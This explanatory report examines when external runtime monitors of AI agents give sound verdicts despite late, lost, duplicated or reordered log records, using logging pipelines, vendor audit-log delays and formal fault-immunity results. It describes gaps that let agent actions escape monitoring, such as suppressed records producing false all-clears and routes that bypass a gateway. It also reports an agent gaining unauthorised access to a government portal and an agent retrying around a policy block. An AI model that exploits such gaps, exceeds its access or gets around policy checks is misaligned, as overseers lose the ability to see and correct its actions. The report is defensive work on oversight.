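# Soundness of external runtime monitors that observe AI agents through delayed logs

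## What a monitor's verdict claims, and when it is sound

Runtime verification checks systems while they run. A program called a monitor follows the steps a system takes, compares them with a written rule, and reports whether the system has broken the rule. The method needs no model of the system's inner workings, so it also suits software that nobody can analyse in advance. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb) gives systems governed by machine learning as an example. AI agents fit that description. A language model chooses their actions, such as editing a file or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Several 2026 papers propose monitors for such agents.

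A monitor normally observes only one run of the system. A violation it detects is therefore informative, but the absence of one does not show that the system is correct (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023, *Uncertainty in runtime verification*). An external monitor has even less to go on, because it runs outside the agents and learns what they did from a log whose entries may arrive late, out of order or not at all.

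### Events, records and verdicts

An *event* is one step the system took: a tool call, a message, an approval. A *record* is the log entry that reports an event. An event can lack a record, and a record can arrive long after its event. The *true trace* consists of all events in the order they occurred. The *received trace* consists of the records the monitor holds at a given moment. Nobody operating a real system has the true trace, but it is the standard of correctness. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "oracle verdict" for the answer one would compute from the true trace, and judges a monitor by comparing its answer with the oracle verdict.

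A *rule* is a condition that a true trace either meets or breaks. A *verdict* is the monitor's output for a rule: violation, no violation, or unknown. A monitor *abstains* when it outputs "unknown".

For example, a software team might run two agents. A Reviewer reads and approves proposed changes, and can later revoke an approval. A Deployer puts changes into production. The team's rule is "no deployment without an earlier approval that has not been revoked". This means that whenever the Deployer deploys a change, the true trace must contain an earlier approval of that change, with no revocation of it in between. If the Reviewer approves a change, revokes the approval and approves the change again, a deployment after the second approval satisfies the rule.

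*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) includes a similar check. It identifies which objects, among those an agent can alter, changed during the run, and compares those changes with the log records of irreversible actions that the runtime approved and executed. The run fails if any change or record lacks a match. The check catches actions that bypassed approval and approved actions that affected the wrong target, which is why the team's rule has to refer to the same change.

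The monitor can be simple. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a typical loop, in which the monitor observes the next event, appends it to the trace, and evaluates every rule on the trace so far. If a rule is violated, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back its action, or escalates. The paper assumes that the event store is a complete and trustworthy record of what the agents did. This is a large assumption, but Taleb and colleagues find that most runtime verification approaches also assume complete and error-free access to the trace.

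### Soundness and detection completeness

Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, in *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, separate two things that one might want from a monitor. *Detection soundness* means that whatever the monitor reports is true: a reported violation is a violation, and a reported satisfaction is a satisfaction. *Detection completeness* means that the monitor reports every violation, or every satisfaction, that there is. Their formal definitions range over all the systems a monitor might watch. For a single run, write T for the true trace, R for the received trace and V(R) for the verdict. Then:

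- A monitor is **sound** if T breaks the rule whenever V(R) is "violation", and T obeys the rule whenever V(R) is "no violation".
- A monitor is **detection-complete** if, whenever T breaks the rule, V(R) becomes "violation" at some point.

A monitor that only ever answers "unknown" is sound, because that answer is never unsound, but it is useless. Kekatos and colleagues exclude such monitors by also requiring liveness, which means that if no event is missing from the received trace, the monitor must reach the oracle verdict within a bounded delay. A monitor that raised an alarm every second would miss no violations, but its alarms would almost always be unsound.

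Detection completeness is a property of a monitor, whereas a *complete log* contains a record of every relevant event in a stated period. Taleb and colleagues use a stricter sense for monitors, in which a complete monitor returns a conclusive verdict whenever it processes an event. They compare twelve methods for monitoring with uncertain or missing events. Nine guarantee soundness, and four of those are complete for some class of rules, but none is complete for all classes. The other three estimate probabilities, and the survey leaves their soundness undetermined.

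Some of this incompleteness would remain even with perfect logs. Francalanza and colleagues show that, for most rules, a sound monitor cannot report both every violation and every satisfaction. Suppose a monitor for the rule "never deploy" had to announce satisfaction for every system that obeys it. One such system does nothing at all, so the monitor would have to announce satisfaction before it observed any events. It would then make the same announcement about a system that was about to deploy, and be wrong. Francalanza and colleagues therefore settle for completeness for either violations or satisfactions, and for "never" rules they choose violations. Achilleos and colleagues likewise note that "always" rules can be monitored for violations but not for satisfaction, because a breach may still occur later.

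A verdict of "no violation" therefore has to refer to a closed period, say from midnight to noon. For a closed period with a complete log, the Reviewer and Deployer rule poses no logical difficulty, since the monitor can check each deployment against what came before it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that its monitor for groups of language-model agents is sound and complete. The paper explains that such a proof is possible because the faults the monitor looks for are conditions on a finished history of operations. A monitor that reads delayed logs lacks that finished history.

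Soundness is usually defined for a monitor that has seen every event so far, so that only the future is uncertain. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), for example, a monitor is sound if it answers "yes" after a finite sequence of events only when every infinite continuation satisfies the rule, and "no" only when every infinite continuation violates it. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) also allows for gaps in the past, because messages may arrive late, out of order or never. It requires a verdict to be correct for every behaviour compatible with the messages received so far. The monitor computes its verdict from those messages alone, so it gives the same verdict in every run that leaves it with the same messages, and that verdict must be correct in all of them.

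Suppose the monitor has received records of an approval of change 17 at 10:00 and a deployment of change 17 at 10:20. One compatible true trace contains only these two events. Another also contains a revocation at 10:10, whose record has not yet arrived. The deployment satisfies the rule only in the first trace, so the only sound verdict is "unknown". If the monitor could show that it had every record of the Reviewer's actions between 10:00 and 10:20, the trace with the revocation would no longer be compatible, and the monitor could soundly clear the deployment.

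### When silence becomes a claim

Now suppose the Deployer puts change 42 into production without approval, and the network loses the record of the deployment. The monitor has no record of change 42, so it raises no alarm. It has missed a violation, so it is not detection-complete, but it is still sound because it has reported nothing false. Then somebody adds a dashboard that shows a green light whenever there is no alarm, or a release script that proceeds unless an alarm stops it. The monitor's code hasn't changed, but the system as a whole is now unsound, because it treats the absence of an alarm as a finding of "no violation", which is false.

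When a monitor can output only alarm or no alarm, it is easy to read no alarm as meaning that the system is clean. Kekatos and colleagues tested such a monitor on a swarm of four robotic platforms with missions planned by a language model. They ran the swarm without faults, then with one relevant message dropped, then with one platform jammed, producing nine incidents. The central monitor merged whatever arrived and could not report that something was missing. It declared the system clean in three of the nine incidents. Because the faults were deliberate and the sample is tiny, the result shows that an ordinary design can do this, but not how often it happens in practice.

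A monitor can go wrong in three ways, which the Reviewer and Deployer example can illustrate with one change each:

| Error | True trace | Received trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False violation | approve 41, deploy 41 | deploy 41 | violation |
| Missed violation | deploy 42 | nothing | unknown, or no answer |
| False all-clear | approve 43, revoke 43, deploy 43 | approve 43, deploy 43 | no violation |

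A *false violation* is a violation that the monitor reports but that did not occur. A monitor that intervenes will pause the Deployer or roll back a legitimate deployment, which delays whoever was waiting for the change, and the team that runs the agents has to find out why. If this happens often, people stop reading the alarms and miss real violations.

A *missed violation* is a violation that the monitor did not report. Any harm it causes falls on the people who use the deployed software, though an unapproved change may be harmless. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* treats detecting a violation and proving its practical effect as separate tasks. An "unknown" verdict at least gives the team a reason to look elsewhere, for instance at the production servers.

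A *false all-clear* is a definite verdict of "no violation" when a violation occurred. It misleads everyone who relies on it, such as the manager who closes the question, the auditor who signs off, and the customer who accepts the auditor's signature. Kekatos and colleagues regard it as worse than a missed detection because whoever receives the verdict cannot tell the case from a truly clean system. An attacker who can suppress a record can therefore obtain a false all-clear. Their definition of soundness also forbids false reports of violations, so a monitor cannot become sound by reporting a violation at every gap in the log.

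The two definite verdicts need different evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that one authenticated action, together with a complete log of the permissions granted, can be enough to contradict a claim that an agent complied. Supporting that claim requires independent records that would show any violating action. For the team's rule, a sound "violation" about change 41 requires the record of its deployment and all of the Reviewer's records about change 41 up to that moment, since an approval record that arrives late would overturn the verdict. A sound "no violation" for the whole morning requires every deployment record from the Deployer and every revocation from the Reviewer. Both verdicts therefore depend on assumptions about missing records, but "no violation" depends on more of them, including some about deployments that the monitor may have no trace of.

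### What the monitor may assume about time

How long to wait for a missing record depends on the system's timing, for which distributed computing has three standard models. A *synchronous* system has known bounds on message delay and on clock skew, the difference between two machines' clocks at the same moment. If every record arrives within five seconds and the network loses none, then five seconds after 10:20 the monitor holds everything the agents sent by 10:20. An *asynchronous* system has no bound on delay, so however long the monitor waits, a record that has not arrived may still be on its way. A *partially synchronous* system has timing that is uncertain within limits, which may apply to message delay or to clock skew. A limit on message delay may exist without anyone knowing its value, or may hold only after an unsettled initial period. A timeout is then useful evidence that a machine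 has gone silent, but it can be wrong. A limit on clock skew affects whether timestamps can establish the order of events. If two clocks may differ by two seconds, a revocation stamped 10:19:59 on one machine and a deployment stamped 10:20:00 on the other could have happened in either order, even if both records arrived promptly.

### Soundness relative to the log

No monitor is sound without conditions. Basin and colleagues prove their guarantee on the assumption that the system's components send no bogus messages. Kekatos and colleagues assume authenticated machines that neither forge nor alter the events they report, and treat a machine that under-reports its own activity as a separate problem. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system that issues certificates for the actions of AI agents. It lists seven assumptions, of which two are cryptographic and the others include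 an honest recorder, a complete trace and a recorder clock that never runs backwards. Under these assumptions, Rhodes and Kang prove that an attacker who gets a certifiable execution past the checks while violating a guarantee must have forged a signature, found a hash collision, or benefited from a failure in the deployment itself.

Trace completeness is one of the assumptions on that list, but it is in doubt when the log is delayed. A soundness proof applies to a real deployment only to the extent that someone has established that every relevant event there was recorded, that each record reached the monitor, where each record belongs in the order of events, and who wrote it.

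## The path from an agent's action to the monitor

Suppose the Deployer puts change 51 into production at 10:20. The record of that deployment normally goes through five steps before the monitor can check it. The *harness*, which runs the agent and calls its tools, creates the record. A buffer in the harness's memory groups it with other records, a collector forwards the group, and a store indexes the records. The monitor then has to query the store to find the record.

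Outsiders often cannot tell how much of this path a given system has. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, favouring ones that describe the runtime in detail. Only 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, though deployed systems may record more than publications disclose.

### Creating the record

If a harness deploys a change before logging it, a crash in between leaves the change live with no record. If it logs first, the log may describe a deployment that never happened. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a partial remedy. The harness saves what it is about to do, with an identifier for the operation, then acts, then saves the result. If it crashes before saving the result, a replacement finds the unfinished entry and retries under the same identifier. To prevent the retry from deploying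 the change twice, the deployment service must return the earlier result, end up in the same state anyway, or force someone to reconcile the two attempts. The monitor can infer from an unfinished entry only that the deployment may have happened.

A record can also reach the monitor without the information a rule needs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the share of relevant actions that appear in the log from the share of required fields that each record preserves. They prove that if a rule needs a certain field and none of the records that bear on the rule contain it, nobody can determine from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log holds. For example, if the harness writes "deployment succeeded" without the change number, the monitor cannot match the deployment to an approval.

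Nian and colleagues also report that agent logs often omit or barely represent retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs between agents. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Their coverage measure also doesn't distinguish a step that did not occur from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of every phase, but they consider the measurement problem unsolved.

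### Waiting in the buffer

OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source standard for collecting records from running software. Its basic record for tracing is the *span*, which describes one operation, such as a tool call, with a start time, an end time and the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies a component called the batch span processor, which keeps finished spans in memory and sends them on in groups. By default, the processor

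- holds at most 2,048 spans and drops spans once the queue is full;
- sends a batch every 5 seconds, or sooner if 512 spans are waiting;
- puts at most 512 spans in a batch and sends one batch at a time;
- cancels an attempt to send after 30 seconds.

If sending fails, the processor drops the whole batch. The exporter, which transmits the data, is responsible for any retries.

These defaults suit a single agent that calls a tool every few seconds. Its records wait up to five seconds and the queue never fills. A burst can come from many agents that share one harness process, or from a harness that creates a span for every file a script reads. Say that the agents finish *r* spans per second for *t* seconds, and that each batch takes *d* seconds to send. The processor can then send at most 512/*d* spans per second. If the queue starts empty, the number of spans lost is roughly

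max(0, (*r* − 512/*d*) × *t* − 2,048).

If 2,000 spans finish per second for ten seconds and each batch takes one second, the processor loses about 12,800 of the 20,000 spans, or 64 percent. If each batch takes a fifth of a second, it loses none. When 5,000 spans finish almost at once, the queue fills before the first batch leaves, and the processor loses up to 2,952 of them.

A slow receiver can cause losses even when agents produce spans at much lower rates. Suppose the agents finish 100 spans per second and the collector stops responding for 30 seconds. The processor is trying to send a batch of 500 spans, and after 30 seconds it cancels the attempt and drops the batch. Meanwhile, 3,000 more spans have finished, but the queue holds only 2,048, so another 952 are dropped, for a total loss of 1,452 spans.

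Implementations differ in what they let users change. The version for the Go programming language, in Debian's *batch_span_processor.go*, sends waiting batches one after another, so it does not wait for the five-second interval during a burst. It also has a setting that makes the program wait when the queue is full. No spans are then lost to overflow, but the agents may stall until there is room.

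A crash loses everything in the buffer. For an agent that produces few spans, that is about the last five seconds of finished spans, which are often the ones an investigator most wants. An orderly shutdown empties the buffer first, but a process that the operating system kills cannot. The processor also handles only finished spans, so the span for a forty-minute deployment cannot leave the harness until the deployment ends. If the harness crashes in the thirty-ninth minute, there may be no span.

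Some records are lost deliberately through *sampling*, which keeps only a fraction of them to reduce costs. OpenTelemetry keeps everything by default, but an operator can set it to keep one run in ten, for example. The decision is made before an operation starts, so it cannot depend on the outcome. One example configuration in the specification always keeps checkouts in an online shop, keeps 10 percent of most other operations, and makes every smaller operation follow the decision for the operation that contains it. A team that adapted this configuration to always keep deployments could still lose some, because a deployment inside an unsampled agent run would be dropped with the rest of the run. A log sampled at 10 percent works well for measuring average speed, but it cannot show that a morning was free of violations, because the missing records may contain some.

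A span can also lose detail. A harness might represent an agent's whole run as one span and attach each tool call to it as a time-stamped note. The specification's default limit lets the software discard notes after the 128th. The software should print a message in its own log when this happens, but the monitor may never receive that log.

### Forwarding, storing and finding the record

The collector is a separate program that receives batches from many harnesses. If the store is unavailable, the collector keeps the batches in memory and retries at increasing intervals. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* gives typical defaults of 1,000 batches for the queue and five minutes for the retries. After five minutes the collector drops the oldest data, and if the queue fills before then, it drops whatever arrives next. If a hundred harness processes each send a batch every five seconds, 20 batches arrive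 per second, so an outage fills the queue in 50 seconds.

If the collector crashes, it loses the queue unless the operator has turned on disk storage, which can also fail or fill up. For higher reliability, OpenTelemetry suggests a dedicated message queue such as Kafka, which holds messages up to its retention limit.

Retries can prevent records from being lost, but they can also duplicate and reorder them. If the store saves a batch but the confirmation is lost, the collector sends the batch again. A batch waiting for a retry may arrive after batches that left the harness later. Duplicates are easier to handle than reordering, because OpenTelemetry gives each span a random identifier and a copy has the same one. If the harness actually deployed change 51 twice, the two deployments would normally have different identifiers.

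Stores add the longest delays. Amazon Web Services (AWS) records calls to its cloud services in a log called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers records within about five minutes of a call on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time. According to AWS's *View your log files*, if a misconfiguration makes the customer's storage unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver records for 30 days, so a record can arrive weeks late. AWS's *CloudTrail concepts* adds that the events appear in no specific order and that the default settings leave out "data events", which include operations on individual stored files.

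Microsoft likewise does not guarantee how soon an event will appear in the audit log of its 365 office products. It says that records from core services such as Teams and SharePoint are typically available 60 to 90 minutes after the event, and that records from other services may take longer.

AWS and Microsoft both used to publish more definite figures. According to the security company Tracebit, AWS quoted a delay of 15 minutes for CloudTrail until it changed its documentation in March 2023. Microsoft kept a table of delays for its audit log until April 2022, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*, and then replaced it with a statement that it guarantees no specific time. Designers can therefore base a monitor's waiting time on typical delays, but they have no maximum to rely on.

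Because logs have different delays, records can also arrive in the reverse order of the actions they describe. Suppose the Reviewer approves change 51 in Teams at 10:00 and the Deployer deploys it through AWS at 10:20. At typical speeds, the deployment appears in CloudTrail at about 10:25 and the approval appears in Microsoft's log between 11:00 and 11:30. For at least half an hour, the monitor can see the deployment but not the approval, although nothing has failed.

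Even a stored record may not reach the monitor. Practical 365's *Purview Audit Standard Searches Still Malfunctioning* reported in late 2024 that one way of searching Microsoft's audit log returned only 120 records, without a warning, even when many more matched. Microsoft may have changed this since. A monitor's own queries can also miss records. If it searches every minute for events that occurred in the past minute, it will never find a record that took five minutes to arrive. To catch late records, it has to search by arrival time or search older periods again.

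### Where to create the records

The builder of a multi-agent system chooses which component writes the log, and this choice determines which events can be recorded. The main options are a log for each agent, a log kept by the orchestrator (the program that assigns tasks to the agents), distributed tracing with spans, a gateway that tool calls must pass through, and recording by the operating system.

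| Source of records | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Log per agent | Each agent's steps, in that agent's own order | The order of steps taken by different agents |
| Orchestrator's log | Tasks assigned, results returned, hand-offs | Tool calls within a task; messages that bypass the orchestrator |
| Distributed tracing | Steps by all agents, linked to the operations that contain them | Unfinished, unsampled and dropped spans; hand-offs that do not pass on the trace identifier |
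| Gateway | Tool calls by all agents, including refused ones | Actions that take another route; steps inside an agent; later effects of a call |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Approvals and purposes; the content of encrypted traffic; effects on other machines |

When each agent has its own log, the approval and the deployment are recorded in different files. To check the rule about deployments, the monitor has to merge the files, usually by timestamps from two different clocks. The orchestrator's log records events in a single order, but it may show only that the Deployer finished its task, not that the task included two deployments.

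Tracing can connect the approval to the deployment directly if the Reviewer passes the trace identifier along with the change, so that the Deployer's spans join the same trace. If the Deployer instead picks up approved changes from a shared folder, its work starts a new trace with no link to the approval, even though both agents recorded everything they did.

A gateway can log every agent's tool calls in one place and write each entry before the call runs. Nian and colleagues found that checking calls before they run and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A gateway's log covers all deployments only if the gateway is the only route to production. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a machine with access to production has another route.

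The operating system can record commands that never pass through the gateway, but it may record only that a program opened an encrypted connection. The monitor would then have to infer that the program deployed change 51. This method also produces far more records per action than the other options, and the burst calculation shows that a high volume can overflow a fixed-size buffer.

A combination of logs is therefore more informative than any single log. If the operating system recorded a connection to the production server and the gateway has no matching call, the team knows to investigate. Nian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about combining methods. Software that observes a run live can monitor only what is inside its own boundary, and a later investigation can combine the surviving evidence but cannot recreate what nobody captured. The choice of logs also matters, since two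 logs from the same harness can share the same gap, and the harness is often the only writer.

### Documented failures

The best-documented gaps in agent logs come from commercial products. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* summarises a disclosure by security researcher Zack Korman about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files. Korman reported that Copilot could give a user a file's contents without the access being recorded in the audit log. Microsoft reportedly classed the fault as "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but chose not to notify customers. A customer who had relied on the log to show that nobody had opened a file would therefore have had no reason to revisit that conclusion.

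*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a different fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Some administrative changes that Microsoft lists as logged were missing from the audit log. Knowles and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, made several of the listed changes, and searched the log. After 30 minutes, it contained two kinds of record related to Copilot Studio. After 24 hours, no more had appeared, and four kinds of change were missing: changes to an agent's authentication, to its logging settings and to who could use it, and the publication of new versions.

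Datadog's researchers could find this gap because they had made the changes themselves and knew what the log should contain. An ordinary customer would have seen only a log with few entries. Waiting 24 hours was sensible, but because no delivery time was guaranteed, the wait alone could not prove that the records would never arrive. Microsoft reproduced the fault on 15 September 2025, which was stronger confirmation.

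Microsoft repaired the logging by early October, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change then appeared. In November two were missing again. Datadog continued to see them only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. A successful coverage test can therefore go out of date within weeks, and a single test may pass by luck when records appear only intermittently.

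Records can also exist for a long time before anyone checks them. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. After a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days after the access. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and began to check the vulnerability.

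Since the review found the incident, OpenAI must have had some record of the run. The most likely explanation for most of the first delay is therefore that nobody had examined the relevant records, not that they arrived late. At that scale, the time until somebody runs the right check can far exceed every buffer and delivery delay on the path. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, but how far that statement can be trusted depends on the company's records of what the agent did.

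Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the government had no notification before 10 September. He said its investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

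## How late, lost and reordered records produce wrong verdicts

Delayed logs can make even a bug-free monitor report violations that never happened and miss ones that did. *What Packets May Come* (Bhargavan, Chandra and colleagues, 2001) describes the problem for network devices. If a monitor sits outside the device and simply compares the inputs and outputs it sees with the specification, buffering and loss can make a correctly working device look wrong.

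### A deployment that looks unapproved

Suppose the Reviewer approves change 61 at 10:00:00 and the Deployer deploys it five seconds later. The two records travel at different speeds:

| Event | Time of event | Arrival of record |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of 61 | 10:00:00 | 10:00:40 |
| Deployment of 61 | 10:00:05 | 10:00:07 |

A monitor that judges each record on arrival finds a deployment without an approval at 10:00:07 and reports a violation. The report is false, because the Deployer obeyed the rule. If the monitor can roll back deployments, it removes a legitimate change 33 seconds before the approval record arrives. Once that record arrives, the monitor can withdraw the alarm if it sorts records by event time, but the alarm stands if it sorts them by arrival, because the approval then comes after the deployment.

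The team could fix this by making the monitor wait a minute after each deployment and then sort the records by event time. At 10:01:05, the monitor would have both records and correctly find no violation.

Suppose there is also a revocation at 10:00:03, but the network loses its record. The deployment now breaks the rule, but at 10:01:05 the monitor has the same two records as before and reaches the same conclusion. It misses the violation, and if it reports "no violation", that report is false. Waiting longer would not help, because the record will never arrive.

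In this case, the monitor that judges on arrival raises a true alarm at 10:00:07, but only by luck. It raises the alarm because no approval has arrived, although one exists. If it withdraws the alarm when the approval arrives, it replaces a true verdict with a false one. As in the earlier example of change 17, the only sound verdict is "unknown".

A delayed record has the same effect as a lost one until it arrives, and it may then be out of order. Between 10:00:07 and 10:00:40, the received trace is the same as if the network had lost the approval. From 10:00:40, the trace contains both records, but in the wrong order.

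### How the error depends on the rule

Other rules fail in different ways when a naive monitor checks them. Such a monitor relies on the order and time in which records arrive, treats every record as a separate event, and assumes that no records are missing.

**"X never happens."** Suppose the rule is that no agent may delete the production database, and an agent deletes it. If the record of the deletion is lost, the monitor misses the violation. If the record arrives late, the alarm does too. Reordering doesn't change the verdict, and a duplicate can at most make one deletion look like two. None of these faults can cause a false violation, because none creates a record of a deletion that never happened.

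The deployment rule has the form **"Y only after X."** Losing an approval record causes the monitor to report a false violation, while losing a deployment or revocation record can hide a real one. Reordering can cause either error. For example, if the Deployer deploys change 62 at 10:00:05 and the Reviewer approves it at 10:00:08, but the approval record arrives first, the monitor misses the violation.

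Two copies of an approval in a row have the same effect as one, but a retry can deliver the second copy much later. If the monitor receives an approval, a revocation, a second copy of the approval and then a deployment, it treats the copy as a new approval and misses the violation. A late copy of a deployment record arriving after a revocation makes the monitor report a false violation.

**"X within d seconds."** A health check must run within 60 seconds after each deployment. The Deployer deploys at 10:00:05 and runs the check in time, at 10:00:50. If the check's record is lost or arrives after the 10:01:05 deadline, the monitor reports a false violation.

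A late deployment record can make the monitor miss a real violation, because the monitor starts counting too late. Suppose the deployment record arrives at 10:00:40, the check runs at 10:01:20, and the check's record arrives at 10:01:22. The monitor measures 42 seconds, but the check actually ran 75 seconds after the deployment. If the deployment record never arrives, the monitor doesn't start counting.

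Reordering can make a timely check appear to come before its deployment, or make an earlier check appear to come after the deployment. A late copy of a deployment record looks like a new deployment that needs its own check. A late copy of a check record can look like the check that a later deployment needed but never received.

Some rules limit how many times an agent may act within a time window, such as at most three payments in any ten minutes. An agent that pays at 10:00, 10:02, 10:04 and 10:06 breaks this rule, but if any one record is lost, the monitor counts only three payments and misses the violation. If the agent makes three payments and one record is duplicated, the monitor counts four and reports a violation that didn't happen.

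When the monitor counts by arrival time, delay can make it report a false violation or miss a real one. Payments at 10:00, 10:04, 10:08 and 10:12 obey the rule. If an outage delays the first three records until 10:12, all four arrive together and the monitor reports a false violation. In the series that breaks the rule, a ten-minute delay to the last record would make the monitor miss the violation. Reordering records does not change a count.

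**"Nobody did X."** A manager asks at noon for confirmation that no agent has read the payroll file since midnight. This resembles "X never happens", but the manager wants a definite "no violation" for a period that has ended. Suppose an agent read the file at 11:58 and its record arrives at 12:04. At noon the log has no record of the read, so the naive monitor wrongly reports "no violation". It can correct the verdict at 12:04 if it dates the record by when the read happened, but it will never correct it if the record is lost.

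| Rule | Loss | Delay | Reordering | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X never happens | Missed violation | Late report | No error | No error |
| Y only after X | False or missed violation | False or missed violation | False or missed violation | False or missed violation, from late copies |
| X within d seconds | False or missed violation | False or missed violation | False or missed violation | False or missed violation, from late copies |
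| At most n in a window | Missed violation | False or missed violation | No error | False violation |
| Nobody did X | False all-clear | False all-clear until the record arrives | No error | No error |

A better monitor can avoid some of these errors. It can discard copies if every record has a unique identifier. With a reliable event time on every record, it can also undo reordering and measure intervals correctly once the records have arrived. Neither method can restore a lost record or show that none is missing.

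*Runtime Verification of Traces Under Recording Uncertainty* addresses recorders that capture values but not exactly when they occurred. A monitor then cannot always tell whether a rule about the past was followed, such as one requiring approval before deployment, so the method includes a third verdict for uncertain cases. Taleb and colleagues list it as the only method in their survey that handles both missing and unordered events, which often occur together in real logs.

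### Rules that are immune to a fault

*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) turns this kind of case-by-case reasoning into a general test. One motivating example is the Mars Science Laboratory rover, whose data reach Earth out of order, with some low-priority messages arriving days late.

They describe a fault as a set of pairs (T, R), where T is the original trace and R is a trace that the fault could turn it into. The basic faults are small:

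- loss removes one record;
- reordering swaps two neighbouring records;
- duplication, which they call "stutter", repeats a record immediately;
- corruption replaces one record with another.

Repeating these steps produces larger faults. Let V(S) be the verdict that a trace S supports at face value, which can be violation, satisfaction or unknown. A rule is *immune* to a fault if the fault never changes the verdict, meaning that V(R) = V(T) for every pair (T, R) in the fault.

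The rule "never delete the database" is immune to reordering, because a deletion violates the rule wherever it appears in the trace. "Deploy only after approval" is not immune, because swapping the approval and the deployment changes the verdict. Immunity depends only on the verdict, not on when the monitor reaches it. Reordering can therefore still delay an alarm about a deletion, which matters if the monitor is meant to help stop the agent.

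If one occurrence of a fault, such as a lost record, can never change a rule's verdict, then no number of occurrences can. Suppose that losing a thousand records changes the verdict. If the records are removed one at a time, the verdict must change at some step. The traces just before and after that step differ by one record, so a single loss can also change a verdict. This argument assumes, as Kauffman and colleagues do, that any sequence of events could be the true trace. Under that assumption, a log that rarely loses records is no safer in principle than one that often does, although it leads to wrong verdicts less often.

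No useful rule is immune to loss. If the network loses every record, the monitor has an empty trace, so its verdict must be "unknown" unless the rule is trivial. An immune rule would have to give the same verdict on every other trace, so it could never produce a definite answer. Kauffman and colleagues find that the only rules immune to loss are ones that cannot be monitored even with a perfect log, such as "X happens infinitely often", which no finite trace can confirm or refute.

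### Deciding whether a rule is immune

For rules that a finite-state machine can express, Kauffman and colleagues give an algorithm that decides immunity. These include every rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for rules about the order of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The algorithm uses one machine that detects violations and another that detects satisfaction, and checks each of them as follows:

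1. Start from each state the machine can reach. Feed in the shortest trace that the fault can alter, and separately the altered version. For loss, this means one record and no record. For reordering, it means two records in either order.
2. Put the two resulting states in the same group, since an immune rule must treat them alike.
3. Feed the same next record to both states and group the results as well. Merge groups that share a state, and continue until nothing changes.
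4. If any group mixes states that signal the verdict with states that do not, the rule is not immune. If neither machine has such a group, it is.

For a single change, ignoring revocations, the violation machine for "deploy only after approval" has three states: Waiting, Approved and Violated. An approval moves it from Waiting to Approved, and a deployment moves it from Waiting to Violated. It never leaves Approved or Violated.

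The test for reordering starts in the Waiting state. An approval followed by a deployment leads to Approved, while a deployment followed by an approval leads to Violated. These two states must share a group, but only Violated signals a violation, so the rule is not immune to reordering. In the test for loss, a recorded approval moves the machine from Waiting to Approved, while a lost approval leaves it in Waiting. Neither state signals a violation, but a deployment then leads to Approved in the first case and Violated in the second, so the rule is not immune to loss either. The rule is immune to immediate duplication because two consecutive copies of a record always lead to the same state as one.

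For a given fault, the running time grows almost in proportion to the number of states in the machine, but the machine can be exponentially larger than the written rule. The method works on sequences without clock times, so it does not directly cover rules with deadlines or windows measured in seconds.

### Verdicts that survive when the rule does not

A rule that is not immune may still be worth monitoring, because one of its verdicts can be reliable. Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict v *trustworthy* for a rule and a fault if, for every pair (T, R), V(R) = v implies V(T) = v. Suppose a rule forbids database deletions and the fault is loss. If the received trace contains a deletion, the true trace does too, because loss cannot add records. "Violation" is therefore trustworthy, but "unknown" is not, because a missing record might have been a deletion. A monitor that reports only trustworthy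 definite verdicts, and otherwise abstains, is sound against the fault even if it cannot detect whether the fault occurred.

When records may be lost, a reported violation is trustworthy exactly when no missing event could have repaired the breach. No missing event can undo a database deletion or a reading of the payroll file, and a fifth payment cannot excuse a fourth that broke a limit of three. But the log may be missing an approval that authorized a deployment or a health check that met a deadline, so a reported violation of either rule may be false.

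Conversely, a "no violation" verdict for a closed period is trustworthy only if no unrecorded event could have caused a violation. None of the five rules meets this condition, because one more deletion, deployment, payment or reading of the file could always have broken the rule. So if any record can be lost, a monitor can soundly report some violations of three of the rules but cannot soundly clear any of the five.

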